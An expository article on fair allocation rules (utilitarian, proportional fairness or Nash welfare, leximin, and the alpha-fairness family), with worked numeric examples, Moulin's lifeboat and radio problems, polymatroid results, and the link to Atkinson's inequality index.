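Prices also link Nash welfare to markets. Suppose two schools share 6 hours in a sports hall and 6 hours in a swimming pool. North School values each hall hour at 3 and each pool hour at 1, while South School values them at 2 and 1. Each school gets 9 tokens, and a hall hour costs 2 tokens and a pool hour costs 1.

North gets 1.5 units of utility per token from the hall and only 1 from the pool, so it spends all its tokens on 4.5 hall hours. South gets 1 unit per token from either, so it is willing to buy the other 1.5 hall hours and all 6 pool hours. The schools have then spent all their tokens, and every hour is sold. North's utility is 13.5 and South's is 9.

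Neither school envies the other, because each could have bought the other's hours for the same 9 tokens. The allocation is also proportionally fair, for the same reason as in the network. At these prices, a bundle that costs c tokens gives a school at most c/9 times its current utility. All the hours together cost 18 tokens, so however they are divided, the two schools' ratios of new utility to current utility add up to at most 18/9 = 2.

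The mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved the general result in 1959 for people who value each good at a fixed amount per unit, according to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024). Eisenberg later extended it to all cases where doubling everything a person has doubles their utility. In 1974, the economist Hal Varian proposed markets in which everyone has equal money as a fair way to divide goods.

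Outside those cases, the two methods can disagree. Suppose two people share 12 hours of home help, and one person's utility is the number of hours while the other's is the square root of the number of hours. With equal money they would buy 6 hours each. The product of their utilities is largest when the first gets 8 hours and the second gets 4, because an extra 1 per cent of hours raises the second person's utility by only half a per cent. The second person then envies the first, valuing their own hours only 71 per cent as much as the first person's. Garg and his co-authors prove that under the largest product, everyone values their own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's if utility functions are concave, meaning that an average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values.

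However, maximising the product is much easier than finding the market prices. It is a standard optimisation problem for all concave utilities, while finding the prices can be intractable even when each person just has a cap on how much they can benefit from each good. There may also be several sets of market prices, and the same person can have very different utilities under different sets.

### When no allocation is proportionally fair

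Suppose the only options for two people are the utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), and lotteries are not allowed. The first two cannot be proportionally fair because someone has zero, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Moving from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 0) raises one person's utility by 900 per cent and lowers the other's by 100 per cent, so (0.1, 0.1) is not proportionally fair either. No option is therefore proportionally fair, although (0.1, 0.1) has the largest product of utilities, 0.01 against 0 for the others.

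If the planner can toss a coin between the first two options, each person can have an expected utility of 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) is proportionally fair. The trouble in the original problem is that a person can lose at most 100 per cent, while someone else's gain has no limit. If the set of possible utilities is convex, the planner can take part of a very large gain without reducing anyone else's utility to zero.

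Nicosia and colleagues show that whether a proportionally fair allocation exists can depend on the size of indivisible items. In a version of their example, two people share storage space of size 1. The first has a file of size 1 and another of size 0.01, and the second has files adding up to 0.02. The planner can give them (1, 0) or (0.01, 0.02). Neither is proportionally fair. The option with the larger product is (0.01, 0.02), which leaves 97 per cent of the space empty. If the first person has two files of size 0.5 instead, the options are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.02). In a move from (0.5, 0.02) to (1, 0), the first person gains 100 per cent and the second loses 100 per cent, so (0.5, 0.02) is proportionally fair.

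They also prove a result for problems in which people are interchangeable, so that swapping utilities between people always gives another feasible vector. A proportionally fair allocation must then give everyone the same utility and have the largest total. This rules out (0.1, 0.1), whose total is only 0.2. People who call an allocation of indivisible things proportionally fair often mean only that it has the largest product of utilities. Some alternatives may still have larger percentage gains than losses.

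### When someone must get nothing

In Moulin's case of the five sinking boats, every option leaves some people with zero, so every product is zero and all five options tie. Using the sum of logarithms doesn't break the tie, since that sum is minus infinity whenever anyone has nothing, as *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) notes.

If the rescuer may draw lots and each person's utility is their chance of rescue, proportional fairness gives each boat a chance proportional to the number of people in it. Moulin would divide the airtime on a radio this way, but he would send the rescuer to the fullest boat. Another approach, common in work on indivisible goods, is to give something to as many people as possible and then maximise the product of their utilities. This sends the rescuer to the fullest boat, but it also ranks (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) above (100, 100, 0), because the first gives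 three people more than zero and the second only two.

A simpler case is one where some people can't gain no matter what the planner does. Mazumdar and colleagues leave those people at their starting point and maximise the product of everyone else's gains.

### Proportional fairness and proportionality

In work on fair division, *proportionality* also means a guarantee that each of *n* people gets a share they value at 1/*n* of the whole or more. The proportionally fair allocation meets this guarantee. The ratios *u*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ are nonnegative and add up to at most *n*, so none can be more than *n*. A person given everything would therefore get at most *n* times the value they already have, which means they already have at least 1/*n* of the whole.

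An allocation can meet the guarantee without being proportionally fair. If the two schools each took 3 hall hours and 3 pool hours, North would have a utility of 12 and South 9, half of what each would get from all 12 hours. Moving to (13.5, 9) would raise North's utility without lowering South's. When the feasible set is not convex, the allocation with the largest product may fail the guarantee. For example, (0.1, 0.1) fails it if each person could get 1 in another allocation.

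The guarantee also has versions for groups. Aziz and colleagues consider voters who approve or disapprove of projects that share a budget. A condition called *average fair share* applies when a group of voters all approve of the same project. If the group is 30 per cent of the voters, the share of the budget that goes to projects a member approves of must average at least 30 per cent across the group. Among the commonly studied rules, only the one that maximises the product meets this condition.

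## Where do the rules agree, and where do they choose differently?

Suppose a planner must choose one of three options for three people and can't mix them.

| Option | Utilities | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 10, 10) | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| B | (3, 8, 8) | 19 | 192 | 3 |
| C | (4, 5, 5) | 14 | 100 | 4 |

A utilitarian planner picks A, a leximin planner picks C, and the proportionally fair option is B. Moving from B to A would give two people 25 per cent more each, but the first person would lose 67 per cent. Moving from B to C would give the first person 33 per cent more, but the others would lose 37.5 per cent each.

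Now suppose a clerk switches the first person's records to a unit one-third the size, which triples that person's numbers. The options become (3, 10, 10), (9, 8, 8) and (12, 5, 5). B now has the largest total, 25, the highest minimum, 8, and the largest product, so all three planners pick it. Two of them have changed their choice even though the options themselves are the same.

Proportional fairness doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility, but the utilitarian rule and leximin do. If we multiply the first person's utilities by ten, options A, B and C become (10, 10, 10), (30, 8, 8) and (40, 5, 5). The utilitarian planner then switches from A to C, because the first person's gains count for more in the total. The leximin planner switches from C to A, because the first person now seems better off.

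Only the size of one person's unit relative to the others' matters here. If everyone's numbers triple, no planner's choice changes.

### Equal shares or equal results

In a second example, three people share one unit of a resource. Each of the first two would get a utility of 10 from the whole unit, and the third would get 1.

| Rule | Shares of the resource | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
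| Utilitarian | (½, ½, 0), or any other split between the first two | (5, 5, 0) | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (3.33, 3.33, 0.33) | 7 |
| Leximin | (1/12, 1/12, 10/12) | (0.83, 0.83, 0.83) | 2.5 |

The leximin planner gives everyone the same utility, which requires giving the third person ten times as much of the resource as either of the others. Compared with equal shares, the third person gains 0.5 in utility and the others lose 2.5 each. If the resource is 12 days of a nurse's time, the nurse spends 10 of them with the third person.

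If the planner normalises the utilities, each person's utility equals their share of the resource. Leximin then divides the resource equally, as proportional fairness does. Every division now has a total utility of 1, so equal shares are also optimal for a utilitarian planner.

The rules no longer conflict, but the third person gets 0.33 in the old units instead of 0.83. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the rates differ. If the third person just reports enjoyment on a smaller scale, comparing the 1 with the 10s was a mistake. But if the rates are patients treated per day, the comparison was sound, and a planner who normalises has chosen to equalise access to the nurse instead of the number of people treated.

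The rules can conflict because of how much the worst-off gain compared with what others lose, how many people are on each side, or a dispute about units.

### Small gains against large losses

The move from B to C in the first example raises the worst-off person's utility by 1 and lowers everyone else's by 3. A leximin planner accepts this move, and would do so however small the gain. A utilitarian planner refuses even the move from A to B, which triples the worst-off person's utility and takes 2 from each of the others. A proportionally fair planner accepts the move from A to B but refuses the one from B to C. Under proportional fairness, a small gain to a person who has 1 balances a loss ten times as large to a person who has 10.

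*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) gives practical examples. After a disaster, crews that start in the cities restore power to more households sooner, but rural areas may then face very long blackouts. Expensive treatment that prolongs the lives of a few gravely ill patients can use up money that would have spared thousands of people a less serious disease. Chen and Hooker think that those in greatest need should get some priority, but that there should be a limit on how much others lose as a result.

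Choosing the largest product can also greatly reduce the total value people receive if someone would otherwise have nothing. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) describe an example in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*. With ten people and ten indivisible goods, only one allocation gives everyone something. One person gets a value of 10 and the other nine get 1 each, for a total of 19. In another allocation, one of those nine drops to 0, but seven rise to 9 and one rises to 10, for a total of 83. The product of the second allocation is zero, so a planner who maximises the product chooses the first, as a leximin planner does.

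The first allocation isn't proportionally fair, because moving to the second would produce gains of 6,500 per cent and a loss of only 100 per cent. No allocation is proportionally fair here, because any such allocation would have the largest product. The planner's choice is easy to defend if zero means no drinking water, but much harder to defend if it means no concert ticket.

### Few against many

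In Moulin's lifeboat problem, a rescuer can reach only one of five sinking boats. Everyone has the same thing at stake, and the boats differ only in how many people they carry. Suppose they carry 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 people. The rescuer may draw lots, and each person's utility is their chance of rescue.

| Rule | Chance of rescue for each boat, fullest first | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|
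| Utilitarian | 100%, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 |
| Proportional fairness | 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 28.5 |
| Leximin | 20% each | 20 |

The leximin planner ignores how many people are in each boat, provided that every boat has someone in it. Proportional fairness takes the numbers into account. If one percentage point of probability moved from the fullest boat to the emptiest, the 40 people in the fullest would each lose a fortieth of their chance, and the 5 people in the emptiest would each gain a fifth of theirs. The losses and the gains each add up to 1, so they balance.

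Moulin sides with the utilitarian planner here. Someone who favours lots could reply that people in the smallest boat have as much to lose as anyone else, and that the utilitarian gives them no chance only because their boat holds fewer people. But with equal chances, the rescuer would leave the 40 people in the fullest boat behind four times out of five.

If the rescuer can't draw lots, the conflict disappears. Every option then gives some people 1 and the rest 0, and a leximin planner prefers the option with the fewest zeros, which is the boat with the most people.

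Leximin doesn't always favour the few, either. In another of Moulin's examples, an office of five people must choose one of six music programmes, each of which pleases two or three of them. The first person gets 10 from a programme they like and 0 otherwise, while the other four have less at stake. A utilitarian planner chooses a programme that pleases the first person and one other, with sorted utilities of (0, 1, 1, 6, 10). A leximin planner chooses one that pleases three of the others, with sorted utilities of (0, 1, 3, 6, 6), because the two lowest utilities are the same and the third-lowest is higher.

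### Disputes about units

Moulin also describes two companies that share a shop with three possible set-ups, which would give them sales of (60, 80), (50, 110) or (30, 150) in thousands of dollars. They can switch between set-ups during the year. A utilitarian planner uses the third set-up all year because it has the largest total. A leximin planner uses the first, because the smaller company always sells less and does best there. The second set-up has the largest product of the two companies' sales.

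Moulin argues that the utilitarian and leximin choices make little sense here, because the difference in the companies' sizes is irrelevant to a fair compromise. He suggests measuring each company's sales as a gain over its worst case, which is 30 for one and 80 for the other. If we also divide each company's gain by the most it could gain, the set-ups score (1, 0), (0.67, 0.43) and (0, 1), and the rules nearly agree. The utilitarian planner uses the second set-up all year. A planner who maximises the product of the scores uses it for seven-eighths of the year and a leximin planner for about 81 per cent, and both use the third set-up for the rest.

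In other cases the units carry information that the planner needs. Suppose doctors discover that the first person's illness in the A, B, C example is three times as serious as they thought, so treatment does three times as much good and that person's numbers triple. The proportionally fair option is still B, just as it was after the clerk changed the units. Chen and Hooker raise this kind of objection to Nash's argument for the product. Nash assumed that changing one person's units should make no difference, and they say this arguably rules out the comparisons between people that we need to judge fairness.

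### An allocation that is best on every count

We can see why tripling one person's numbers made the planners agree by comparing the options on their lowest utility, then on the sum of their two lowest, then on the sum of all three.

| Option | Lowest | Two lowest | All three | Lowest, after tripling | Two lowest, after tripling | All three, after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 21 | 3 | 13 | 23 |
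| B | 3 | 11 | 19 | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 22 |

No option has the largest number in all three columns in the original units, but B does after the tripling. We call a feasible vector the *most equal*, or what economists call *Lorenz dominant*, if for every *k* its *k* lowest utilities add up to at least as much as the *k* lowest in any other feasible vector.

Where a most equal vector exists, it is best under all three rules. It has the largest total, because we can set *k* to the number of people. It is leximin-best, because a better vector would have a larger sum at the first position where the sorted lists differ. It also has the largest product, by a classical theorem that *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2009) uses. The theorem says that one vector has sums at least as large as another's for every *k* exactly when every symmetric, increasing and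 concave welfare function scores it at least as high. Symmetric means that it doesn't matter who gets which utility, and concave means roughly that equal gains count for no more as people become better off.

The three rules can also agree when there is no most equal vector. If the options are (4, 4, 13) and (3, 6, 10), all three planners choose (4, 4, 13), although its two lowest utilities add up to 8 and those of (3, 6, 10) add up to 9.

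Goel and colleagues also use these sums to measure how close an allocation comes to satisfying everyone. In the original A, B, C example, the best sums are 4, 11 and 21. B reaches 75, 100 and 90 per cent of them, so it scores at least 75 per cent of the maximum on every welfare function of this kind that equals zero when everyone has nothing. The minimum is 25 per cent for A and 67 per cent for C.

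### When people are interchangeable

The rules agree if the feasible set is convex and symmetric (any reordering of a feasible vector is also feasible). Take a feasible vector with the largest possible total *S* for *n* people, and average it with all its reorderings. The average gives everyone *S*/*n*, and it is feasible because the set is convex. It is best under every rule because it has the largest total, and no feasible vector can have a minimum above *S*/*n* or a product above (*S*/*n*)ⁿ. This argument fails without convexity. For example, if the options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), a utilitarian planner picks one of the first two and a leximin planner picks the third.

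In an example of Moulin's, Jones and Smith mix two ingredients. For each unit of utility, Jones needs half a unit of A and one of B, while Smith needs one of A and half a unit of B. With 12 units of each ingredient, every rule gives Jones and Smith 8 units of utility each. If the supply of B doubles, Jones can reach 24 but Smith still only 12, so the feasible set is no longer symmetric. The utilitarian rule then gives Jones 24 and Smith 0, and proportional fairness gives Jones 12 and Smith 6. Leximin still gives each of them 8 and leaves the extra B unused.

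### All-or-nothing benefits

Suppose three neighbours share a washing machine that is free on Saturday, Monday and Tuesday. Dora and Emil can use it only on Saturday, but Fay can use it on any of the three days. Each neighbour values a full day they can use at 1, and days can be split. Leximin gives Dora and Emil half of Saturday each and Fay the other two days, so their values are (½, ½, 2).

This is also the proportionally fair schedule. Under any schedule, Dora and Emil together get at most 1, and all three get at most 3. The ratios of new to old utility add up to

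2*u*(Dora) + 2*u*(Emil) + ½*u*(Fay) = 1½ × (Dora and Emil's total) + ½ × (everyone's total),

which is at most 1½ + 1½ = 3, as proportional fairness requires. The utilitarian planner accepts any schedule in which nobody holds a day they can't use, including this one.

Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, report that leximin and maximizing the product of utilities always give the same utilities when people share divisible goods that are each worth 1 or 0 to them. The same is true if a lottery must give each person exactly one item, a result they credit to a 2004 paper by Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin. With other values, the two rules can differ. In one of Aziz and Brown's examples, one person values two goods at 3 and 2, and another values them at 1 and 0. Leximin gives utilities of (2, 1), maximizing the product gives (2.5, 0.83), and the utilitarian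 planner gives everything to the first person.

In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) study goods that can't be split, under *matroid-rank valuations*. Each extra good is worth 1 or 0 to a person, and a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it. For example, a student either wants a course or doesn't, and gains nothing more from a second course that meets at the same time as the first. They prove that every Pareto optimal allocation then has the largest possible total value, because if the total could be larger, some chain of exchanges would give one person one more useful good and leave everyone else as well off.

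They also prove that the leximin allocations are exactly those with the largest product of utilities. In one of their examples, six items go to two groups. The utilities (4, 2) and (3, 3) both have the largest total, 6, but (3, 3) is better under leximin and has a product of 9 instead of 8. Whenever an allocation with the largest total utility isn't leximin-best, a similar chain of exchanges moves one unit of utility from one person to another who has at least two fewer, which raises the product. *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2021) shows that an allocation that wastes nothing has the largest product exactly when it is the most equal, as measured by the sums of the lowest utilities.

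The rules can disagree even when benefits are all-or-nothing, if people share the same good. In another of Moulin's examples, five people listen to one radio. The first likes only station *a* and the second only *b*. The third likes *c* and *d*, the fourth *d* and *e*, and the fifth *c* and *e*. A utilitarian planner never plays *a* or *b*, because a minute of any other station pleases two people. A leximin planner plays *a* and *b* for two-sevenths of the time each and the others for one-seventh each, so that everyone hears a station they like 29 per cent of the time. The product of the listeners' utilities is largest when each station plays a fifth of the time, which gives the first two people 20 per cent and the others 40 per cent. Moulin prefers this, because he thinks the three flexible listeners deserve some reward.

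### Limits on what groups can receive

The neighbours' washing days and the student courses are both *polymatroid* problems. In a polymatroid, every group of people has a cap on its combined utility, and any nonnegative utilities within all the caps are feasible. Adding a person to a group never lowers its cap, and raises it by no more than adding the same person to a smaller group within it would. For example, Dora and Emil each have a cap of 1, their joint cap is also 1, and the cap for all three neighbours is 3.

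Every Pareto optimal vector in a polymatroid has the same total, the cap for the whole population. The conditions on the caps guarantee that if two groups have reached their caps, so has the group that combines them. So if everyone belongs to some group at its cap, the whole population is at its cap. If the total is lower, someone belongs to no such group and can gain without anyone else losing.

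A 1995 theorem by Arie Tamir, cited in *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025), shows that every polymatroid contains a most equal vector. A theorem by Satoru Fujishige, described in *Convergence to Lexicographically Optimal Base in a (Contra)Polymatroid* (2023), shows that this vector also has the smallest sum of squares among the vectors with the largest total, so a planner can find it by solving a single optimisation problem. *Egalitarian solution for games with discrete side payment* (2020) gives a similar result for whole-number utilities.

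The 12 hours of home help form a polymatroid, with individual caps of 2, 4 and 10 and a total cap of 12, so (2, 4, 6) is best under every rule. The network with one long-distance user and two local users does not form a polymatroid. The long-distance user needs capacity on both links, so each unit they give up lets the local users gain two in total. The leximin rates are (3, 3, 3), which total 9, the proportionally fair rates are (2, 4, 4), which total 10, and the utilitarian rates are (0, 6, 6), which total 12.

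Bai and colleagues note that changing one person's units usually destroys this structure. For example, the divisions of one unit of a resource among three people form a polymatroid if we measure each person's utility by their share. If we instead multiply the shares by 10, 10 and 1, total utility ranges from 1 to 10 across the Pareto optimal vectors, and the rules disagree.

A polymatroid still has a most equal vector if people start with different amounts of utility from elsewhere, though it may be a different vector. Schoot Uiterkamp (2022), in *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*, proves that a closed, bounded and convex set has a most equal vector for every choice of starting amounts only if its Pareto optimal vectors form the same kind of set as in a polymatroid. Jones and Smith's original feasible set, where all the rules chose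 (8, 8), does not meet this condition. If Jones already has 6 units of utility from elsewhere, the utilitarian and proportionally fair choices still give each of them 8 from the ingredients, for final utilities of (14, 8). A leximin planner instead gives Jones 4 and Smith 10, so both end up with 10.

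## Are the rules special cases of one welfare function?

Almost. The utilitarian rule and proportional fairness belong to one family of welfare functions, *alpha-fairness*, and leximin is the limit that the family approaches. The planner picks a number α, zero or above, and chooses the feasible vector with the highest score

*W*(*u*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

When α is 0, the score is the sum of everyone's utilities. When α is 2, it is −Σᵢ 1/*u*ᵢ. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the planner uses Σᵢ ln *u*ᵢ instead. The logarithm fits because subtracting the same constant from every allocation's score doesn't change which one is highest, and with that subtraction each person's term becomes (*u*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), which approaches ln *u* as α approaches 1.

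Of the three earlier options, (1, 10, 10), (3, 8, 8) and (4, 5, 5), the planner picks the first if α is below about 0.44, the second if α is between about 0.44 and just over 3, and the third if α is larger.

Values of α below 1 allow a planner to leave someone with nothing. At α = ½, the vector (0, 16) scores 8 and (1, 4) scores only 6. At α = 1 or more, a zero makes the score minus infinity, so (1, 4) scores higher even if the 16 is replaced by a larger number. On a convex set where everyone can get something, however, any α above 0 ensures that they do, because the marginal value of a person's utility grows without limit as that utility approaches zero.

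### The rate of exchange between people

The slope of each term is 1/*u*^α, so a small gain *d* to someone with utility *u* adds about *d*/*u*^α to the score. On a convex set, an allocation *p* with no zeros therefore has the highest score exactly when every feasible *u* satisfies

Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ^α ≤ 0.

At α = 1 this is the percentage condition for proportional fairness, and at α = 0 it means no feasible vector has a larger total.

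The slopes also imply that a small unit of utility for a person at *u*ᵢ is worth (*u*ⱼ/*u*ᵢ)^α small units taken from a richer person at *u*ⱼ. If one person has 10 and another has 20, the planner will take up to one small unit from the richer person to give one to the poorer when α is 0, two when α is 1, four when α is 2, and 1,024 when α is 10.

This exchange rate determines how three people should share one unit of a resource when the first two would each get a utility of 10 from all of it and the third would get 1. If *r*ᵢ is the utility person *i* would get from the whole unit and *s*ᵢ is their share, the planner equalises the marginal welfare of each person's share, which is *r*ᵢ^(1−α) *s*ᵢ^(−α). The shares are therefore proportional to *r*ᵢ^((1−α)/α).

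| α | Shares of the resource | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) | (4.76, 4.76, 0.05) | 9.6 |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (3.33, 3.33, 0.33) | 7.0 |
| 2 | (0.19, 0.19, 0.61) | (1.94, 1.94, 0.61) | 4.5 |
| 10 | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | (1.01, 1.01, 0.80) | 2.8 |

As α approaches 0, the exponent grows without bound and the third person's share vanishes. As α grows, the exponent approaches −1 and the shares approach the leximin ones. In the row for α = 2, each of the first two people has √10 times as much utility as the third, so the planner would give up 10 units of either's utility for one unit of the third's. Moving the resource trades utility at exactly that rate, so the planner stops there.

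The family also covers cases where the numbers of people differ rather than the rates. In the problem of the five sinking boats, each boat's chance of rescue is proportional to the number of people aboard raised to the power 1/α. Moulin sets a version of this as an exercise, with radio stations and their fans. For boats of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 people, α = 2 gives chances of about 30, 26, 18, 15 and 11 per cent. The expected number of people saved is then about 25, compared with 28.5 under proportional fairness and 20 under leximin.

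### Why a large alpha leads to leximin

When α is above 1, the planner is in effect minimising a sum of penalties, 1/*u*ᵢ^(α−1). Suppose leximin ranks *u* above *v*. Their sorted lists agree up to some position and then *u* has the larger entry, say *x* against *y*. The entries below that position carry the same penalties in both vectors, so they cancel. If *m* entries remain, the penalties in *u* add up to at most *m*/*x*^(α−1), and those in *v* to at least 1/*y*^(α−1). So *u* has the higher score as soon as

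(*x*/*y*)^(α−1) > *m*.

Since *x* is larger than *y*, some α is large enough.

The limit as α → ∞ is leximin, not just maximin, because equal entries cancel when two allocations are compared. For example, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 6) tie under maximin, but the second scores higher under every α.

The α needed to match leximin depends on the options. Leximin ranks (1.01, 1.01) above (1, 100), but alpha-fairness does so only when α is above about 71. If the first vector is (1.001, 1.001), α has to be above about 694. For any α, alpha-fairness and leximin rank some pair of options differently. No member of the family is therefore leximin, as expected, since no welfare function represents leximin.

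The chosen allocations can also approach the leximin one without reaching it. In the network with two links of capacity 6, one long-distance user and two local users, the long-distance user's rate is 6/(1 + 2^(1/α)), which is 2 at α = 1, 2.90 at α = 10 and 2.99 at α = 100. The leximin rate is 3.

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, prove that the rates approach the max-min fair ones as α grows, in any network of this kind. If the rates settled on some other allocation, some user could gain a little at the expense only of users with higher rates. As α rises, the ratio of that user's welfare gain to each loser's welfare loss would grow without limit, while the number of losers stays fixed. The planner would therefore prefer the change once α was large enough, so the rates could not settle there.

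*A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (2015) bounds how large α must be for the α-fair allocation to approximate the max-min fair one. The bound applies when the constraints limit weighted sums of users' shares, as link capacities do. The two allocations are within ε of each other once α is at least ln(*K*)/ε, where *K* grows with the number of users, the largest coefficient in the constraints and the spread in users' weights. For ε = 0.01, that is about 690 if *K* is 1,000 and about 1,380 if *K* is a million.

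The cancelling works only because the score is a sum with a separate term for each person. Suppose a planner instead scores vectors by *M* times the lowest utility plus the total. As *M* grows, the lowest utility takes priority, but the limit isn't leximin, because (2, 2, 8) and (2, 4, 6) tie for every *M*, while leximin prefers (2, 4, 6). Bosmans, in *Extreme inequality aversion without separability*, shows that without separate terms, extreme aversion to inequality can lead to rules other than leximin. So it matters whether the planner has good reason to use a sum of separate terms.

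### Deriving the family from principles

Moulin derives the whole family from a few requirements on how a planner ranks utility vectors. Two modest ones are that a vector must rank higher if someone gains and nobody loses, and that the ranking must not depend on who has which utility. A third, *continuity*, requires that a small enough change in utilities never overturns a strict preference. Leximin fails this requirement. It ranks (1 + *d*, 1 + *d*) above (1, 100) for every positive *d*, however small, but ranks (1, 1) below (1, 100).

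*Independence of unconcerned people* means that if someone has the same utility under two options, the level of that utility doesn't affect how the options compare. Moulin argues that without this condition, a planner would have to decide exactly who counts as part of the problem, even among people the decision doesn't affect.

Some well-known ways of judging inequality fail this requirement. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) notes that the Gini coefficient corresponds to a welfare function that weights incomes by inverse rank. For three people, one such function is three times the lowest income plus twice the middle one plus the highest. Suppose two people could have (4, 4) or (1, 9). If the third person has 0 either way, the scores are 12 and 11, so the planner prefers (4, 4). If the third person has 10 either way, the scores are 30 and 31, so the planner prefers (1, 9). Someone who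 thinks people's rank in society matters may see this as a reason to reject the requirement.

By a theorem of Gérard Debreu and William Gorman, any continuous ranking of three or more people's utilities that meets these requirements can be represented by a score of the form Σᵢ *g*(*u*ᵢ), where *g* is the same increasing function for everyone.

*Independence of common scale* then determines the shape of *g*. It means that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't matter whether the planner counts in cents or dollars. The property applies only to positive utilities. It is weaker than the property that distinguishes proportional fairness, which allows each person's utility to be multiplied by a different positive number.

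Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012), in *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, show how the proof works for data networks. Sums of *g*(*au*) and sums of *g*(*u*) must rank all vectors in the same way, which is possible only if they differ in unit and zero:

*g*(*au*) = *b* *g*(*u*) + *d*,

where *b* and *d* depend on *a* but not on *u*. Differentiating both sides with respect to *u* once, then again, and dividing the second result by the first gives

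*a* *g*″(*au*) / *g*′(*au*) = *g*″(*u*) / *g*′(*u*).

Setting *u* to 1 shows that *a* *g*″(*a*)/*g*′(*a*) is the same number for every *a*. If we call that number −α, then *g*′(*a*) must be proportional to *a*^(−α), and integrating gives a power of *a* or, when α is 1, the logarithm. This also means that when a person's utility rises by 1 per cent, the value of giving them a further unit falls by about α per cent. Economists had already used the same functions in the theory of risk, where they describe someone whose attitude to a bet stays the same when all its stakes double.

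Borst and colleagues also prove a version that depends only on what the planner chooses. In networks where every link has some local traffic, if multiplying all capacities by the same number always multiplies everyone's rate by that number, the planner must be using alpha-fairness, possibly with weights. Scoring each user by ln(1 + rate) fails this test, because in the two-link network the long-distance user would get 28 per cent of each link when capacity is 6 and 31 per cent when it is 12. Borst and colleagues think this scaling property matters because internet traffic and capacity have tended to grow multiplicatively.

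So far the family includes powers such as *u*², which correspond to negative values of α. With squares, (10, 0) scores 100 and (5, 5) scores 50, so the planner would take from the poor to give to the rich. The *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle* rules this out. It requires that if utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, keeping their total the same and narrowing the gap between them, the new allocation must not rank lower. A sum of *g*(*u*ᵢ) satisfies this exactly when *g* is concave, so α must be at least 0. The utilitarian rule (α = 0) satisfies it only weakly, since it is indifferent to such transfers.

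Leximin satisfies the transfer principle and both independence requirements in Moulin's derivation. The only requirement it fails is continuity, so it is a limiting case of the family rather than a member.

### Changing the scale is not moving the zero

Moulin points to a different family of scores, −Σᵢ *e*^(−*qu*ᵢ) with *q* above 0, whose ranking doesn't change when the same amount is added to everyone's utility. The exchange rate between two people then depends on the difference between their utilities, not on the ratio. If *q* is 0.1, a unit for someone at 10 is worth 2.7 units for someone at 20, and the rate is the same between people at 110 and 120. In the α family with α = 2, these rates are 4 and about 1.2. As *q* increases, the second family also moves from the utilitarian rule towards leximin, but it doesn't include proportional fairness.

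*Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) confuses the two requirements. The paper studies how to choose a few people to pass health or safety information through a social network. It uses the power family and lists principles that lead to it, but in place of independence of common scale it gives "affine invariance", which requires the ranking to stay the same when the planner multiplies all utilities by any positive *a* and then adds any *b*.

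The power family doesn't have this property. Under the product rule, (1, 4) ranks below (2, 2.1), because the products are 4 and 4.2. Adding 10 to every entry changes the products to 11 × 14 = 154 and 12 × 12.1 = 145.2, which reverses the ranking. The plain sum is the only score that belongs to both the power and the exponential families. Taken literally, the printed principles would therefore allow only one continuous ranking, the utilitarian one.

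The slip doesn't undermine the paper's result about transfers, which applies to any sum of the same strictly concave function across people. But the zero point matters for every α above 0, and a reader who relied on the printed principle might conclude that it doesn't.

### From income inequality to data networks

The family predates its use in networks. Rahmattalabi and colleagues trace it to a 1938 paper by the economist Abram Bergson, and in 1970 Anthony Atkinson used it to measure income inequality. Aaberge et al. (2017), an article on Atkinson's work, credits the 1970 paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and notes that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently proposed similar ideas.

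Atkinson's method starts from the *equally distributed equivalent*: the income that would give the same score as the actual distribution if everybody had it. The index is the proportion by which this falls short of the average income. Statistical Odds & Ends' *What is the Atkinson index?* (2021) gives the formula, for a parameter ε other than 1, as

*A* = 1 − (average of *x*ᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of *x*ᵢ).

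Economists call α *inequality aversion* and write it as ε. With α = 2, the three earlier options give the following results.

| Utilities | Average | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10, 10) | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| (3, 8, 8) | 6.3 | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| (4, 5, 5) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

The third option is the most equal, but the second has the highest equivalent, and so the highest welfare. The equivalent equals the average multiplied by one minus the index. This formula separates how much there is from how evenly people share it.

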